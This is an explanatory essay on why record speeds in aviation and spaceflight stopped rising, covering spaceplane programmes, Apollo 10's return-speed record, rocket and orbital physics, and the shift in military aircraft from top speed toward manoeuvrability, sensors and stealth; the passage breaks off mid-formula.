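Dyna-Soar was one of two routes to a winged spacecraft that the Air Force tried around 1960. Boeing was building it to ride into orbit on a Titan III rocket and glide back to a runway. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the program in December 1963, when it was well advanced. Pentagon reviews had found no military mission that justified it, and simple capsules were already carrying people to orbit.

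Aerospaceplane was a set of studies for a vehicle that would reach orbit mainly on air-breathing engines. In August 1960, Alexander Kartveli, the chief designer at Republic Aviation, presented a plan to build a Mach 2.3 fighter-bomber, then bombers for Mach 4.25 and Mach 7, and finally a scramjet vehicle for Mach 25. The plan followed the same pattern of rising speeds as the forecasters' curves. Supporters expected demand to grow to as much as 20 million pounds of payload launched into orbit each year by 1970.

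An Air Force committee reviewed the designs that December. It found that they broke no physical laws but relied on a combination of optimistic estimates, with "practically no experimental data" to support them. Some designs would have collected oxygen during flight by liquefying and purifying about 0.8 tons of air every second. By October 1963 Aerospaceplane had attracted so much ridicule that another Air Force panel recommended dropping the name. Congress removed the funding soon afterwards.

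### The National Aero-Space Plane

The idea returned in the 1980s because President Reagan's missile defence programme seemed likely to need hundreds of satellites and a cheaper way to launch them. In 1984 Anthony duPont, an engine designer, produced a concept for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. His concept became the starting point for the National Aero-Space Plane, or NASP, and its planned test vehicle, the X-30.

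In his February 1986 State of the Union address, Reagan promised a "new Orient Express". By the end of the 1990s, he said, it could take off from Dulles Airport near Washington and enter orbit or reach Tokyo within two hours. Tokyo is about 6,800 miles away, so a two-hour flight requires an average of about Mach 5, while orbit requires Mach 25. The X-30 would have carried two crew members and test instruments, and any airliner would have needed a separate programme.

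DuPont's design was light because it left out landing gear, a fuel reserve and rockets for leaving orbit. Arthur Thomas, a scramjet engineer who helped promote the idea, later said duPont had been "optimistic everywhere", including about drag, engine performance and structural weight. Thomas and his colleagues went ahead because they thought even a partial success would be exciting. The estimated weight then rose nearly eightfold.

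| Design | Take-off weight (lb) |
|---|---|
| DuPont's concept, 1984 | 52,650 |
| Government baseline, 1986 | 80,000 |
| Five contractors' first designs | 175,000–375,000 |
| Programme design, 1992 | 400,000 |
| Version thought necessary for orbit | At least 450,000 |

Fuel made up 54 percent of duPont's design by weight, leaving 46 percent for everything else. In 1989 a National Research Council panel concluded that fuel would have to make up about 75 percent, leaving 25. Heppenheimer calculates that the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket would just meet this requirement if its tanks were filled with NASP's fuel. That stage was an aluminium shell with five engines and no wings, cockpit, landing gear or heat protection. Designers later improved the figures by adding denser propellants, but the 1992 design was still expected to fall about 3,000 feet per second short of orbital speed.

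NASP's managers had hoped that computer simulations could make up for missing test data. Robert Williams of DARPA recalled that a talk in 1984 convinced them they could "compute our way to Mach 25, with high confidence". But the simulations could not reliably predict where smooth airflow over the skin would turn turbulent, and turbulence greatly increases heating and drag. At Mach 7, measurements of where this happened varied by a factor of 20 between tests. Wind tunnels couldn't supply the missing data, since none in the United States could test a complete scramjet above Mach 8 for more than an instant.

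In the article *The National Aero-Space Plane* (1988), GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the cost at more than $3.3 billion by 1994 but considered the possible benefits too great to give up. Its *National Aerospace Plane* (1992) reported that the total could reach $17 billion, up from a 1986 estimate of $3.1 billion. GAO expected the research phase alone to cost $1.9 billion. It found that the engine lacked thrust at low speeds and that the X-30 might be too heavy to reach orbit.

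The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also reviewed the programme in 1992. It recommended much more research before anyone built the vehicle, because engine performance, turbulence, control and weight were all too uncertain. By then the Cold War had ended and the military case had weakened. Annual funding fell from a peak of $320 million in 1989 to $140 million in 1993 and $60 million in 1994. In January 1995 the Air Force rejected a much smaller plan for uncrewed tests and began closing the programme.

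The reviews found that a single-stage spaceplane's success depended on several uncertain quantities all turning out well, and most turned out worse than duPont had assumed. They did not prove that such a plane was impossible. Rockets could already reach orbit, so there was little reason to keep paying for another way to get there. The National Aero-Space Plane, the successor needed to continue the envelope curve, had a design, presidential support and well over a billion dollars, but it was never built.

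### Hypersonic flight since 1995

Scramjets have since worked in flight, but only on small uncrewed vehicles that needed rockets to get them up to speed. An Australian team flew the first in July 2002, on a project that cost less than $2 million. The engine ran for about five seconds at above Mach 7. NASA's X-43A reached Mach 9.65 in November 2004 and ran its engine for 10 to 12 seconds. Thrust roughly equalled drag, so the vehicle could barely hold its speed, let alone accelerate toward orbit. The Air Force's X-51A reached only Mach 5.1 in May 2013, but its scramjet ran for about three and a half minutes.

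Hypersonic missiles have advanced further than aircraft because they don't need to protect passengers, land or fly twice. Russia announced in 2019 that its Avangard glide weapon had entered service, and China displayed its DF-17 the same year. A rocket accelerates each weapon, which then glides and manoeuvres toward its target. The Atlas missile of the late 1950s already delivered its warhead at about Mach 20, and the main advance since then is the ability to change course within the atmosphere.

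Private companies have flown a few test vehicles and announced much more ambitious aircraft. Stratolaunch's uncrewed Talon-A2 exceeded Mach 5 in December 2024 and again in March 2025, landing on a runway both times. Like the X-15, it is rocket-powered and launched from a carrier aircraft. Hermeus flew an uncrewed, subsonic test aircraft in May 2025 and has proposed a 20-seat airliner, Halcyon, that would cruise at Mach 5, slower than the X-15 flew in 1961. Apart from spacecraft, only uncrewed vehicles have flown faster than the X-15.

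## Apollo's speed record and crewed spaceflight since 1969

Thomas Stafford, John Young and Eugene Cernan flew to the Moon in May 1969 on Apollo 10, the rehearsal for the first Moon landing. Stafford and Cernan took the landing craft to within nine miles of the surface. On 26 May all three returned to Earth at 39,897 km/h (24,791 mph), which is still the fastest anyone has travelled.

Earth's gravity supplied almost all of the spacecraft's final acceleration. *Day 8, part 35* (Woods, Wheeler and Roberts, 2018), an annotated transcript of the flight, records that the spacecraft was 41,600 miles out and moving at 7,300 mph about four and a half hours before it reached the atmosphere. The crew fired their thrusters once more, which changed their speed by about 1 mph, and gravity added the other 17,500 mph.

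### The fall from the Moon

An object falling toward Earth reaches a speed v given by

v² = u² + 2GM(1/r − 1/D)

where D is its starting distance from Earth's centre, r is its final distance, and u is its speed at the start. G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of Earth; together they come to 398,600 km³/s². The table assumes a fall from rest that ends 6,500 km from Earth's centre, about where a returning capsule meets the atmosphere.

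| Starting distance | Final speed (km/h) | Final speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 km | 37,190 | 23,110 |
| 400,000 km, roughly as far as the Moon | 39,540 | 24,570 |
| 800,000 km | 39,710 | 24,670 |
| Unlimited | 39,870 | 24,770 |

Falling from twice the Moon's distance adds only 100 mph to a craft's arrival speed. Starting the fall at 1,000 mph adds only about 20 mph, because the starting speed and the speed gained in the fall combine as squares.

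Apollo 10 holds the record because its crew returned from the Moon on a faster trajectory than the other Apollo crews. The figures below are from *Project Apollo Statistical Tables* (Orloff, 2024), converted to miles per hour.

| Mission | Speed added to leave the Moon (mph) | Hours to reach Earth | Speed on reaching the atmosphere (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 10 | 2,509 | 54 | 24,760 |
| Apollo 8 | 2,399 | 57 | 24,696 |
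| Apollo 11 | 2,236 | 60 | 24,678 |
| Apollo 12 | 2,074 | 72 | 24,625 |

Apollo 10's engine added 435 mph more than Apollo 12's, which shortened the trip home by 18 hours, but the crew reached Earth only 135 mph faster. All nine Apollo crews that returned from the Moon reached Earth at speeds within about 150 mph of one another. A better engine could have sent a heavier spacecraft, but that spacecraft would have fallen back to Earth at nearly the same speed.

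The tables also help explain why the record has more than one published value. Apollo 10 was still speeding up as it fell into the thin upper air, and it peaked about half a minute later at 24,816 mph, the figure Guinness World Records uses. NASA's figure of 24,791 mph lies between the speed at entry and the peak.

### Orbital and escape velocity

A spacecraft in a circular orbit is also falling, but it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing the ground. The speed this requires is

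v = √(GM / r)

A spacecraft in a circular orbit 190 km up travels at about 28,000 km/h (17,400 mph). This speed doesn't depend on the spacecraft's mass, so a two-tonne capsule and a 420-tonne space station need the same speed at the same height. A craft that goes faster climbs away from that orbit, and one that goes slower drops toward the atmosphere. Higher orbits are slower, so the International Space Station, about 400 km up, travels at 27,600 km/h.

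Escape velocity, the speed at which an object will never fall back, is √2 (about 1.41) times the circular orbital speed at the same height. Forecasters who drew orbit and escape as successive steps on a transport curve were therefore plotting two speeds set by Earth's gravity, which better rockets could not raise. Crews reached orbital speed in 1961 and came very close to escape velocity in 1968.

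People could still go faster than escape velocity if they had a more distant destination. Robotic capsules have returned from other parts of the solar system at up to 13 km per second, or 29,000 mph, according to the University of Queensland's *Artemis II re-entry explained*. Heating is a serious problem at these speeds, but it doesn't set a fixed limit just above Apollo 10's record.

### The rocket equation

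A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backward. The rocket equation relates the gain to the amount of propellant:

Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀ / m₁)

- Δv is the change in speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance.
- vₑ is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket.
- m₀ is the mass before the engine fires, including propellant.
- m₁ is the mass afterwards.

When Apollo 11 left the Moon, for example, the spacecraft weighed 36,966 pounds before the burn and 26,793 pounds after it, and gained 2,236 mph. Dividing that gain by the natural logarithm of the mass ratio, 0.322, gives an exhaust speed of about 6,950 mph. The table assumes the same engine and final weight, but larger gains in speed.

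| Speed gained (mph) | Propellant (lb) | Compared with Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,236 | 10,200 | 1 |
| 4,471 | 24,200 | 2.4 |
| 6,707 | 43,600 | 4.3 |
| 17,430, enough for low orbit | 303,000 | 30 |

The propellant a rocket needs grows faster than the speed it must reach, because the rocket must also accelerate the propellant it has not yet burned. Real rockets need even more because larger tanks weigh more, although dropping empty stages reduces the amount. The Saturn V that launched Apollo 10 weighed about 6.5 million pounds. The capsule that splashed down weighed 10,901 pounds, so NASA launched roughly 600 pounds for every pound it recovered.

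A higher exhaust speed would reduce the propellant needed, but the energy in chemical fuels limits that speed. The Saturn V's upper stages already burned hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic combination in common use, with an exhaust speed of about 4.1 km per second. The main engines of the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's current Moon rocket, reach about 4.4 km per second.

NASA could have broken Apollo's speed record in the 1970s. An Apollo spacecraft that burned another 11,400 pounds of propellant just before reaching Earth would have entered the atmosphere 10 percent faster. But it would have had to carry that propellant to the Moon and back, its heat shield would have faced about a third more heating, and the crew would have got home almost no sooner.

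### The plan for Mars and the retreat to low orbit

In September 1969 the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, sent President Nixon a plan for spaceflight after Apollo. It proposed a reusable shuttle, a space station that would eventually house 50 to 100 people, a Moon base, nuclear rockets and a crewed flight to Mars in the 1980s. The more ambitious versions would have roughly doubled NASA's annual budget, to $8 billion or more.

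NASA's budget was already shrinking. The agency received 4.4 percent of federal spending in 1966, 2.3 percent in 1969 and just under 1 percent in 1975. In recent years it has received about 0.4 percent. Its spending fell from $5.9 billion in 1966 to about $3.3 billion in 1974, while prices rose by half, so the agency lost more than 60 percent of its buying power.

NASA began to scale back Apollo in 1968, before any crew had reached the Moon, when it decided not to order more Saturn V rockets. It cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 and two more landings that September, which made Apollo 17, in December 1972, the last Moon landing of the program.

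Nixon approved only the shuttle, in January 1972. NASA had expected it to fly about 50 times a year, but its busiest year, 1985, had nine flights. The shuttle carried crews from 1981 to 2011 and never went higher than about 400 miles. American, Soviet and international space stations also kept their crews in low orbit. In 2024 a private mission, Polaris Dawn, climbed to about 870 miles, higher than anyone since Apollo 17, but its top speed was still about 18,000 mph.

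Budget cuts ended the Moon flights, but they don't explain why speed stopped growing exponentially, because even the planned Mars flight would barely have raised the record. A ship leaving low orbit for Mars by the most fuel-efficient route needs about 25,500 mph, only 3 percent more than Apollo 10's record. Continuing the postwar trend from 1969 would have required about 200,000 mph by 1983, and even the slower average growth since 1830 would have required nearly 50,000. Nuclear engines, with perhaps twice the exhaust speed of engines burning hydrogen and oxygen, might have allowed a faster trip, but nothing in the plan came close to those speeds.

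### Artemis II

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and carried four astronauts beyond low Earth orbit, the first crew to do so since Apollo. NASA (2026) lists the thrust of its SLS rocket at liftoff as 8.8 million pounds, about 15 percent more than the Saturn V's. The crew flew around the far side of the Moon without landing, reached 252,756 miles from Earth, about 4,100 miles beyond the Apollo 13 record, and splashed down on 10 April. By the formula for a falling object, the extra distance would have added about 3 mph to their return speed.

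OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) gave the predicted return speed as 24,661 mph, and officials later reported 24,664 mph, so Apollo 10's 1969 record still stands. The usually quoted margin of 127 mph probably exaggerates the difference, because the Artemis II figure seems to be the speed on reaching the atmosphere. At that point, Apollo 10 was only about 96 mph faster.

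NASA had no reason to try for the record. The heat shield had lost more material than expected on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and NDTV reports that engineers kept the same shield but changed the path through the atmosphere to reduce heating. Artemis III, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, so the next chance to beat Apollo 10 will be the lunar landing mission NASA hopes to fly in 2028. Return speeds from the Moon vary enough that a flight might break the record unintentionally.

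### One destination or a regular service

The Planetary Society's *Apollo 10* puts the direct cost of the flight at $350 million, or $2.95 billion in 2019 dollars. That is nearly $1 billion per astronaut, excluding the cost of developing the rocket. The United States paid because President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, ahead of the Soviet Union. The speed was a by-product of going to the Moon. The government, the programme's only customer, had already stopped ordering rockets in 1968. Once astronauts had landed, it had most of what it wanted and cancelled three of the later landings. Only 28 people have flown to the Moon, including the four on Artemis II.

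Airliners have kept flying at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707 because daily ticket sales pay for the fuel, the crews and eventually the next aircraft. A government can fund far faster travel for a single purpose, but that travel lasts only as long as the purpose does. A chart of speed records does not distinguish between the two.

Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, so governments, mostly, have a recurring demand for travel at 17,000 mph in low orbit. But they are paying for research and a presence in space, and they need the speed only to keep the station from falling.

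### Point-to-point rockets

Rockets could in principle carry ordinary travellers between cities. In 2017 Elon Musk proposed using the vehicle that became Starship, the very large reusable rocket his company SpaceX is developing, for this. He said it could fly from New York to Shanghai in 39 minutes and reach anywhere on Earth in under an hour.

By late 2026 Starship had not carried anyone, and no company offered passenger flights of this kind. NASA plans to test landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin with an Orion crew in orbit in 2027. The US Air Force has studied rockets for urgent cargo, but in 2025 it suspended a plan to build landing pads on Johnston Atoll, a Pacific wildlife refuge, after objections about the seabirds there.

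A rocket flight between cities needs nearly as much speed as an orbital one. Ignoring the air, the lowest launch speed that will carry a vehicle between two places is

v = v₀ · √(2s / (1 + s))

where v₀ is the orbital speed at ground level, about 17,700 mph, and s is the sine of half the angle between the two places as seen from Earth's centre. London and New York are 50 degrees apart, so s is 0.42 and the speed is about 13,600 mph. The flight would take some 22 minutes, compared with more than six hours by airliner.

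The rocket equation gives the propellant this saving would require. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km per second, and 1.5 km per second added for gravity and air resistance during the climb, the rocket needs almost 8 tonnes of propellant for each tonne that arrives. Most of that is oxygen, which is cheap, but about 1.7 tonnes is methane. The airliner in the earlier London–New York example burns 0.2 tonnes of fuel for each tonne that arrives, so the rocket uses more than eight times as much fuel, not counting any needed for landing.

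Safety may be a bigger obstacle. Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights, about one in 68, killed everyone aboard, whereas airliners have about one death per 13.7 million boardings. Launch noise would probably also require the pads to be well offshore, and the boat trips at both ends could easily take longer than the flight.

If a company solved these problems and enough people bought tickets, passengers would travel between London and New York about 24 times as fast as they do on an Airbus A350, but still more slowly than Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961.

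## Military aircraft after the race for top speed

The F-86 Sabre, the main American fighter of the Korean War, first flew in 1947 and could reach about 690 mph. Within 17 years, Lockheed had flown a military aircraft more than three times as fast. No air force has revealed a faster crewed jet since.

| Aircraft | First flight | Top Mach number | Approximate mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-86 fighter | 1947 | 0.9 | 690 |
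| F-104 fighter | 1954 | 2.2 | 1,450 |
| F-4 fighter | 1958 | 2.2 | 1,450 |
| MiG-25 interceptor (Soviet) | 1964 | 2.8 | 1,850 |
| XB-70 bomber | 1964 | 3.1 | 2,020 |
| SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft | 1964 | 3.3 | 2,193 |
| F-15 fighter | 1972 | 2.5 | 1,650 |
| F-22 fighter | 1997 | about 2 | 1,320 |
| F-35 fighter | 2006 | 1.6 | 1,060 |

The three fastest aircraft all first flew in 1964. Published top speeds usually assume an aircraft with no weapons under its wings. Riccioni (2000), a retired Air Force colonel and aircraft designer, complained in *The F-22 Program*, a hostile report, that the F-15 had never demonstrated its Mach 2.5 top speed in combat configuration on a realistic mission.

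### The SR-71's record and its engine

Eldon Joersz set the SR-71's speed record of 3,529.56 km/h over a straight course in California on 28 July 1976. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, put the flight in its class for turbojet landplanes, according to FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*. Rocket planes such as the X-15 don't qualify for that class. FAI later retired the class when it changed its rules.

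The previous record, set in May 1965, was 3,331.5 km/h, according to FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)*. It belonged to the YF-12A, a fighter version of the same Lockheed design with the same type of engine. The new record, set eleven years later, was 6 percent faster.

That engine, the Pratt & Whitney J58, worked as an ordinary turbojet with an afterburner up to about Mach 2. At higher speeds, large tubes carried some air from the middle of the compressor around the hottest parts of the engine and into the afterburner. The inlet did most of the compressing by slowing the incoming air.

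Slowing the air also heated it. The SR-71's flight manual limited air entering the compressor to 427°C, and by the heating formula given for the X-15, air at −56°C reaches that temperature at Mach 3.34. FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) puts the record flight at Mach 3.3 and 80,600 feet. That was close to the engine's limit, so going much faster would have required a different engine.

### Why air forces stopped paying for speed

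The XB-70 was meant to fly to Soviet targets at Mach 3 and above 70,000 feet, where its designers expected few defences to reach it. In May 1960 a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about that height. The Air Force began training its bomber crews to fly low instead, where the curve of the Earth hides an aircraft from distant radars. But air is about 17 times as dense at sea level as at 70,000 feet, and drag at a given speed increases in proportion to density, so no bomber could fly at Mach 3 that low.

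Ballistic missiles were also taking over the bomber's main task. They could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, while an XB-70 would have needed three hours or more, and nobody could intercept them. President Kennedy reduced the XB-70 programme to a research project in 1961, and only two of the aircraft flew. Later American bombers were slower. The B-1A of 1974 was designed for about Mach 2.2, the B-1B that entered service in the 1980s reaches about Mach 1.25, and the stealthy B-2 is subsonic.

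Satellites also displaced fast reconnaissance aircraft, although more slowly. In August 1960 the first film capsule recovered from an American spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights before it. The SR-71 remained useful because it could arrive when a satellite was not overhead, and enemy fire never brought one down. High operating costs and better satellites explain the Air Force's first retirement of the aircraft in 1989 more convincingly than missiles do, since its speed and height still protected it.

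*The U.S. Combat Aircraft Industry 1909-2000* (Lorell, 2003), a history written for the Pentagon, describes how each further gain in speed and altitude became harder and much more expensive as jet technology matured. The services had ordered several Mach 3 fighters and bombers by the end of the 1950s, but gradually found that speeds far above Mach 1 added little military value. Lorell also mentions a counterargument that aircraft like the XB-70 were worth their cost because they forced the Soviet Union to spend scarce money on a response.

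Fuel was part of the expense. The General Electric F110, the engine in most F-16s, gives about 17,000 pounds of thrust at sea level without its afterburner and burns 12,000 pounds of fuel an hour. With the afterburner, thrust rises by 70 percent and fuel use more than quadruples, to 55,000 pounds an hour. An F-16 carries about 7,000 pounds of fuel internally, which would last less than eight minutes at that rate.

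### How fast fighters flew in combat

Pilots hardly ever flew at their aircraft's top speeds. Riccioni states that six American aircraft types capable of Mach 2.2 never exceeded Mach 1.4 in combat over North Vietnam, in ten years and hundreds of thousands of sorties. He gives no source, and he was campaigning against an expensive supersonic fighter.

Better evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War. CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2015 study by a Washington defence research group, used detailed interviews with the coalition pilots who shot down 33 Iraqi aeroplanes. No American aircraft exceeded 650 knots (about Mach 1.03 at 12,000 feet) in any of these fights, even when the target was flying at 700 knots or more.

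Turning explains much of this. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the load on the aircraft in multiples of its weight. In a 5 g turn at high altitude, the radius is 0.9 miles at Mach 0.9 and 4.5 miles at Mach 2. Pilots without help from radar rarely spot an approaching fighter more than about three miles away, so a pilot who turned at Mach 2 would lose sight of the enemy.

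In Vietnam, American crews usually had to identify a target by eye before firing, which brought them into this kind of fight. General William Momyer, quoted in *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*, said the requirement took away the advantage of detecting a MiG at 30 to 35 miles. *The Phantom Menace* (Hankins, 2013) reports that by the end of the first long bombing campaign in 1968, the loss ratio between F-4s and the slower, simpler MiGs was nearly one to one.

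The Air Force then changed its requirements. Its 1972 request for a lightweight fighter specified combat at Mach 0.6 to 1.6, the range in which studies of recent wars suggested most fighting would occur, according to Military Wiki. The winning design, the YF-16, could reach Mach 2 but spent only 12 of its first 376 flight hours above the speed of sound, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition*.

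### Energy-manoeuvrability

John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot, and the mathematician Thomas Christie developed a better way to compare fighters in the early 1960s. They treated an aircraft's height and speed as two forms of one store of energy, which a pilot can convert back and forth. Per pound of aircraft, that energy is

E = h + V² / 2g

where h is the height. The rate at which the pilot can add to it is the specific excess power:

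Pₛ = V · (T − D) / W

Here T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. The result is in feet per second, like a rate of climb.

Suppose a 25,000-pound fighter is flying at 900 feet per second with 15,000 pounds of thrust. In straight flight with 5,000 pounds of drag, its Pₛ is 360 feet per second, so it can climb at that rate without slowing down. A hard turn might raise the drag to 20,000 pounds, which lowers Pₛ to −180 feet per second. The pilot must then give up 180 feet of height or about 4 mph of speed every second. A fighter that loses energy more slowly in the same turn will eventually get behind its opponent.

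An aircraft reaches its top speed in level flight where Pₛ falls to zero. It then has no spare power to climb, accelerate or turn, so top speed is a poor guide to how it will fight. Boyd compared American and Soviet aircraft across the whole range of speeds and heights. According to a history on the aviation website Secret Projects, he found that the MiG-21 outmanoeuvred the F-4 in most conditions and that every opponent outclassed the F-111, a large American fighter-bomber.

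Alarm about a fast Soviet aircraft, the MiG-25, helped Boyd's side win the argument. After the Soviet Union showed it near Moscow in July 1967, many Pentagon officials feared that the F-4 could not deal with it. The Pentagon responded with the F-15, which Lorell describes as the first Air Force fighter since the F-86 designed primarily for dogfights. The F-15 had about the same top speed, ceiling and empty weight as the F-4 but far more specific excess power. The MiG-25 turned out to be a poor dogfighter, and its designers had reportedly built it to intercept the XB-70.

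### Sensors, missiles and stealth

Manoeuvrability later lost some of its value too, because pilots increasingly fired before they could see the enemy. These figures come from CSBA, and the missile rates are the share of launches that succeeded.

| Measure | Vietnam, 1965–1968 | Gulf War, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Range at which a fighter's radar detects a target | about 15 nautical miles | 40 or more |
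| Sparrow, radar-guided missile | 8% | 51% |
| Sidewinder, heat-seeking missile | 16% | 67% |

The opponents and the pilots' training also differed between the two wars, so better missiles don't account for the whole improvement. But the gain in radar was larger than it looks. A radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of its power and sensitivity, so going from 15 to 40 miles against the same target takes roughly a fiftyfold improvement in the two combined.

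Large aircraft carrying long-range radar let fighter pilots learn of enemy planes from even farther away. In 27 of the 33 Gulf War engagements, a radar aircraft detected and identified the Iraqi plane before the fighters did, typically when it was 70 nautical miles away. On the first day, two Iraqi MiG-21s flew at supersonic speed toward four American F/A-18s. A radar crew warned the Americans when the MiGs were 15 nautical miles away, 45 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The Americans shot down both MiGs within 20 seconds. Data links now send this information directly to cockpit displays. CSBA cites a simulation study in which pilots with data links had more than double the kill ratio of pilots with only voice radio.

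Stealth works on the other side's radar. Engineers shape an aircraft and choose its materials so that it reflects little energy back to the transmitter. The same fourth-root rule applies:

detection range ∝ σ^(1/4)

where σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how large the target appears. Cutting σ by a factor of 10,000 reduces detection range to one tenth. A radar that could see an ordinary fighter at 200 miles would then see the stealthy one at 20, and at 560 mph the defenders would have about two minutes' warning instead of 21. An ordinary fighter would have to approach at 5,600 mph, or about Mach 8.5, to give them as little time.

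The US Air Force often compares the F-22's radar cross-section to an insect's, and Airman Magazine's *Airframe* describes it as smaller than a bumblebee's. Riccioni objected that the figure reported to Congress covered only radars within 20 degrees of the nose. The aircraft could appear much larger to radars in other directions or at lower frequencies.

The heat of high-speed flight also makes an aircraft easier to detect. CSBA calculates that heat sensors could detect a fighter at Mach 1.8 from about three times as far away as one at Mach 0.8. Even after accounting for the faster aircraft's speed, the enemy gets 40 percent more warning time.

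In *Assessing the Impact of Exponential Growth Laws on Future Combat Aircraft Design*, Kopp (2010) contrasts the exponential growth of computing, data storage and imaging sensors with the much slower growth of airframe performance. Designers put more of their effort into the parts that were improving fastest, so anyone who still measured fighters by older standards such as top speed could miss the progress.

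*Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) fitted a regression to 19 American fighters that had flown before 1960, estimating each aircraft's first flight from its top Mach number, reliability, payload and missile range. The regression dated six of seven later fighters four to eight years too early. It placed the F-16's first flight in 1967, but the aircraft flew in 1974. Each additional Mach number added almost seven years to the estimated date, so the F-35's low top speed would make its estimated date earlier. The model had no term for turning performance or stealth.

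### What speed still buys

Speed still has some military value. A missile launched at 1,000 knots starts with four times the kinetic energy of one launched at 500, so it flies farther. A fast fighter can also leave more easily after firing. The F-22 can cruise above Mach 1.5 without using its afterburners, an ability called supercruise, according to Air Combat Command's *F-22 Raptor*. Joint Base Langley-Eustis reports that F-22s have dropped guided bombs at Mach 1.5 from 50,000 feet. Without air resistance, such a bomb would travel about 15 miles forward as it fell, compared with 9 miles if released at Mach 0.85.

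Supercruise still reduces a fighter's range. In CSBA's example, a fighter that can reach targets 800 nautical miles away at Mach 0.8 can reach only 600 at Mach 1.8. Riccioni thought the F-22 carried too little fuel to make supercruise useful. Fuel made up 29 percent of its take-off weight, and he considered 35 percent the minimum for a practical supersonic mission.

The newest programmes treat supersonic speed as useful but do not try to raise the maximum. In March 2025 the US Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47, which it hoped to fly in 2028. Figures released that May gave the F-47 a top speed above Mach 2, the same as for the F-22, but a combat radius of more than 1,000 nautical miles, against the F-22's 590. China has flown two new tailless combat aircraft since December 2024 without publishing their speeds. A tailless aircraft is harder to see on radar but also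 harder to manoeuvre sharply. Lockheed Martin proposed a hypersonic successor to the SR-71 in 2013, but nobody has publicly confirmed a flight.

### A plateau without airlines or noise rules

Air forces don't depend on ticket sales, and the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States did not apply to them. But the Pentagon was cancelling aircraft over cost by the early 1960s, so *Aircraft Design Integration and Affordability*, a NATO paper, exaggerates when it describes Cold War designers as having few constraints other than technical feasibility. Lorell counts 122 development programmes for crewed military aircraft in the 1950s and 39 in the 1960s and 1970s.

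Air forces also stopped buying ever-faster aircraft, so sonic booms and airline economics cannot be the only reasons flight stopped getting faster. SR-71 crews routinely flew above Mach 3 for more than twenty years while new fighters came out slower, which shows that engineers had not reached the limit of what they could build. Air forces preferred to spend the money on other kinds of performance.

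The military plateau may also have contributed to the civil one. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (Paulisick, 1972), a joint government study, identified 51 major advances in aviation since 1925 and credited military sponsors with about 70 percent of them. The first jet airliners grew directly out of this work, and Concorde's engine descended from one built for a British bomber. Forecasters had expected transports to follow combat aircraft to higher speeds after a delay. Once air forces stopped paying for faster engines and airframes, airliner manufacturers would have had to finance much more of that development themselves.

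## Record speeds compared with speeds in regular service

Three astronauts hold the human speed record, while airlines carry several billion passengers a year at about 560 mph. Forecasters in the 1960s plotted record speeds and speeds in regular service on the same curve. The two grew at different rates and stopped rising at different times.

### Four series since 1930

All speeds in the table are in miles per hour.

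| | Crewed record | Fastest passenger service | Typical long-haul airliner | All travel, North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1930 | 358 | 180 | 125 | roughly 9 |
| 1950 | 957 | 310 | 225 | 16 |
| 1970 | 24,791 | 565 | 560 | roughly 22 |
| 2000 | 24,791 | 1,350 | 560 | 36 |
| 2026 | 24,791 | 565 | 560 | probably near 36 |
| Stopped rising | 1969 | 1976 | about 1958 | after 2000 |

Passenger service here means scheduled flights that anyone can buy a ticket for, which excludes the SR-71 and the capsules that take crews to space stations. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) gives the airliner speeds for about 1930. Large airliners of 1930 cruised at 125 mph, and the Boeing 247 reached 180 mph in 1933. In 1970 a few airlines still flew the Convair 990, which was nominally about 50 mph faster than the 747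 used in the table.

The last column is distance travelled divided by time spent travelling. Schäfer (2007), in *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility*, estimates that North Americans covered 30 km a day in 1950 and 70 km in 2000, probably with about the same daily travel time, which he puts at 1.2 hours. The 1970 value is an interpolation. The 1930 value is extrapolated back from 1950 at 2.7 percent a year, the growth rate of American travel per person since 1880 according to Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer (1998), in *Toward Green Mobility*.

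Between 1950 and 1970, the speed record for crewed vehicles grew by 17.7 percent a year, the typical airliner's speed by 4.7 percent, and the average speed of all travel by less than 2 percent. A forecaster could therefore have found a doubling time anywhere from four to forty years, depending on the series.

Early speed records were a fairly good guide to how fast passengers would later travel. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, beat the 1929 record of 358 mph in regular service in 1952, and Concorde passed the 1948 record of 957 mph in 1976. But no passenger service has matched the records set in 1956 or later. The record speed for a crewed vehicle was three times the speed of a typical airliner in 1930 and 44 times in 1970.

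### Why a record curve can only rise

A record is the highest speed reached up to a given date:

R(t) = max v(s), for all s ≤ t

The record speed R can't fall, because it is the highest speed reached so far. The fastest service available at time t counts only vehicles still flying, so its speed falls when an operator retires the fastest one.

When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, the top speed available to paying passengers fell by 58 percent, from 1,350 mph to about 565. The record curve did not change, just as it had not changed when the Moon flights ended in December 1972. From then until Artemis II in April 2026, nobody flew much faster than about 18,000 mph, so for 53 years the highest speed people reached was more than a quarter below the record.

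Records also rise by chance. Suppose pilots make n flights in identical aircraft, and only luck and weather affect their speeds. The expected number of records, counting the first flight, is

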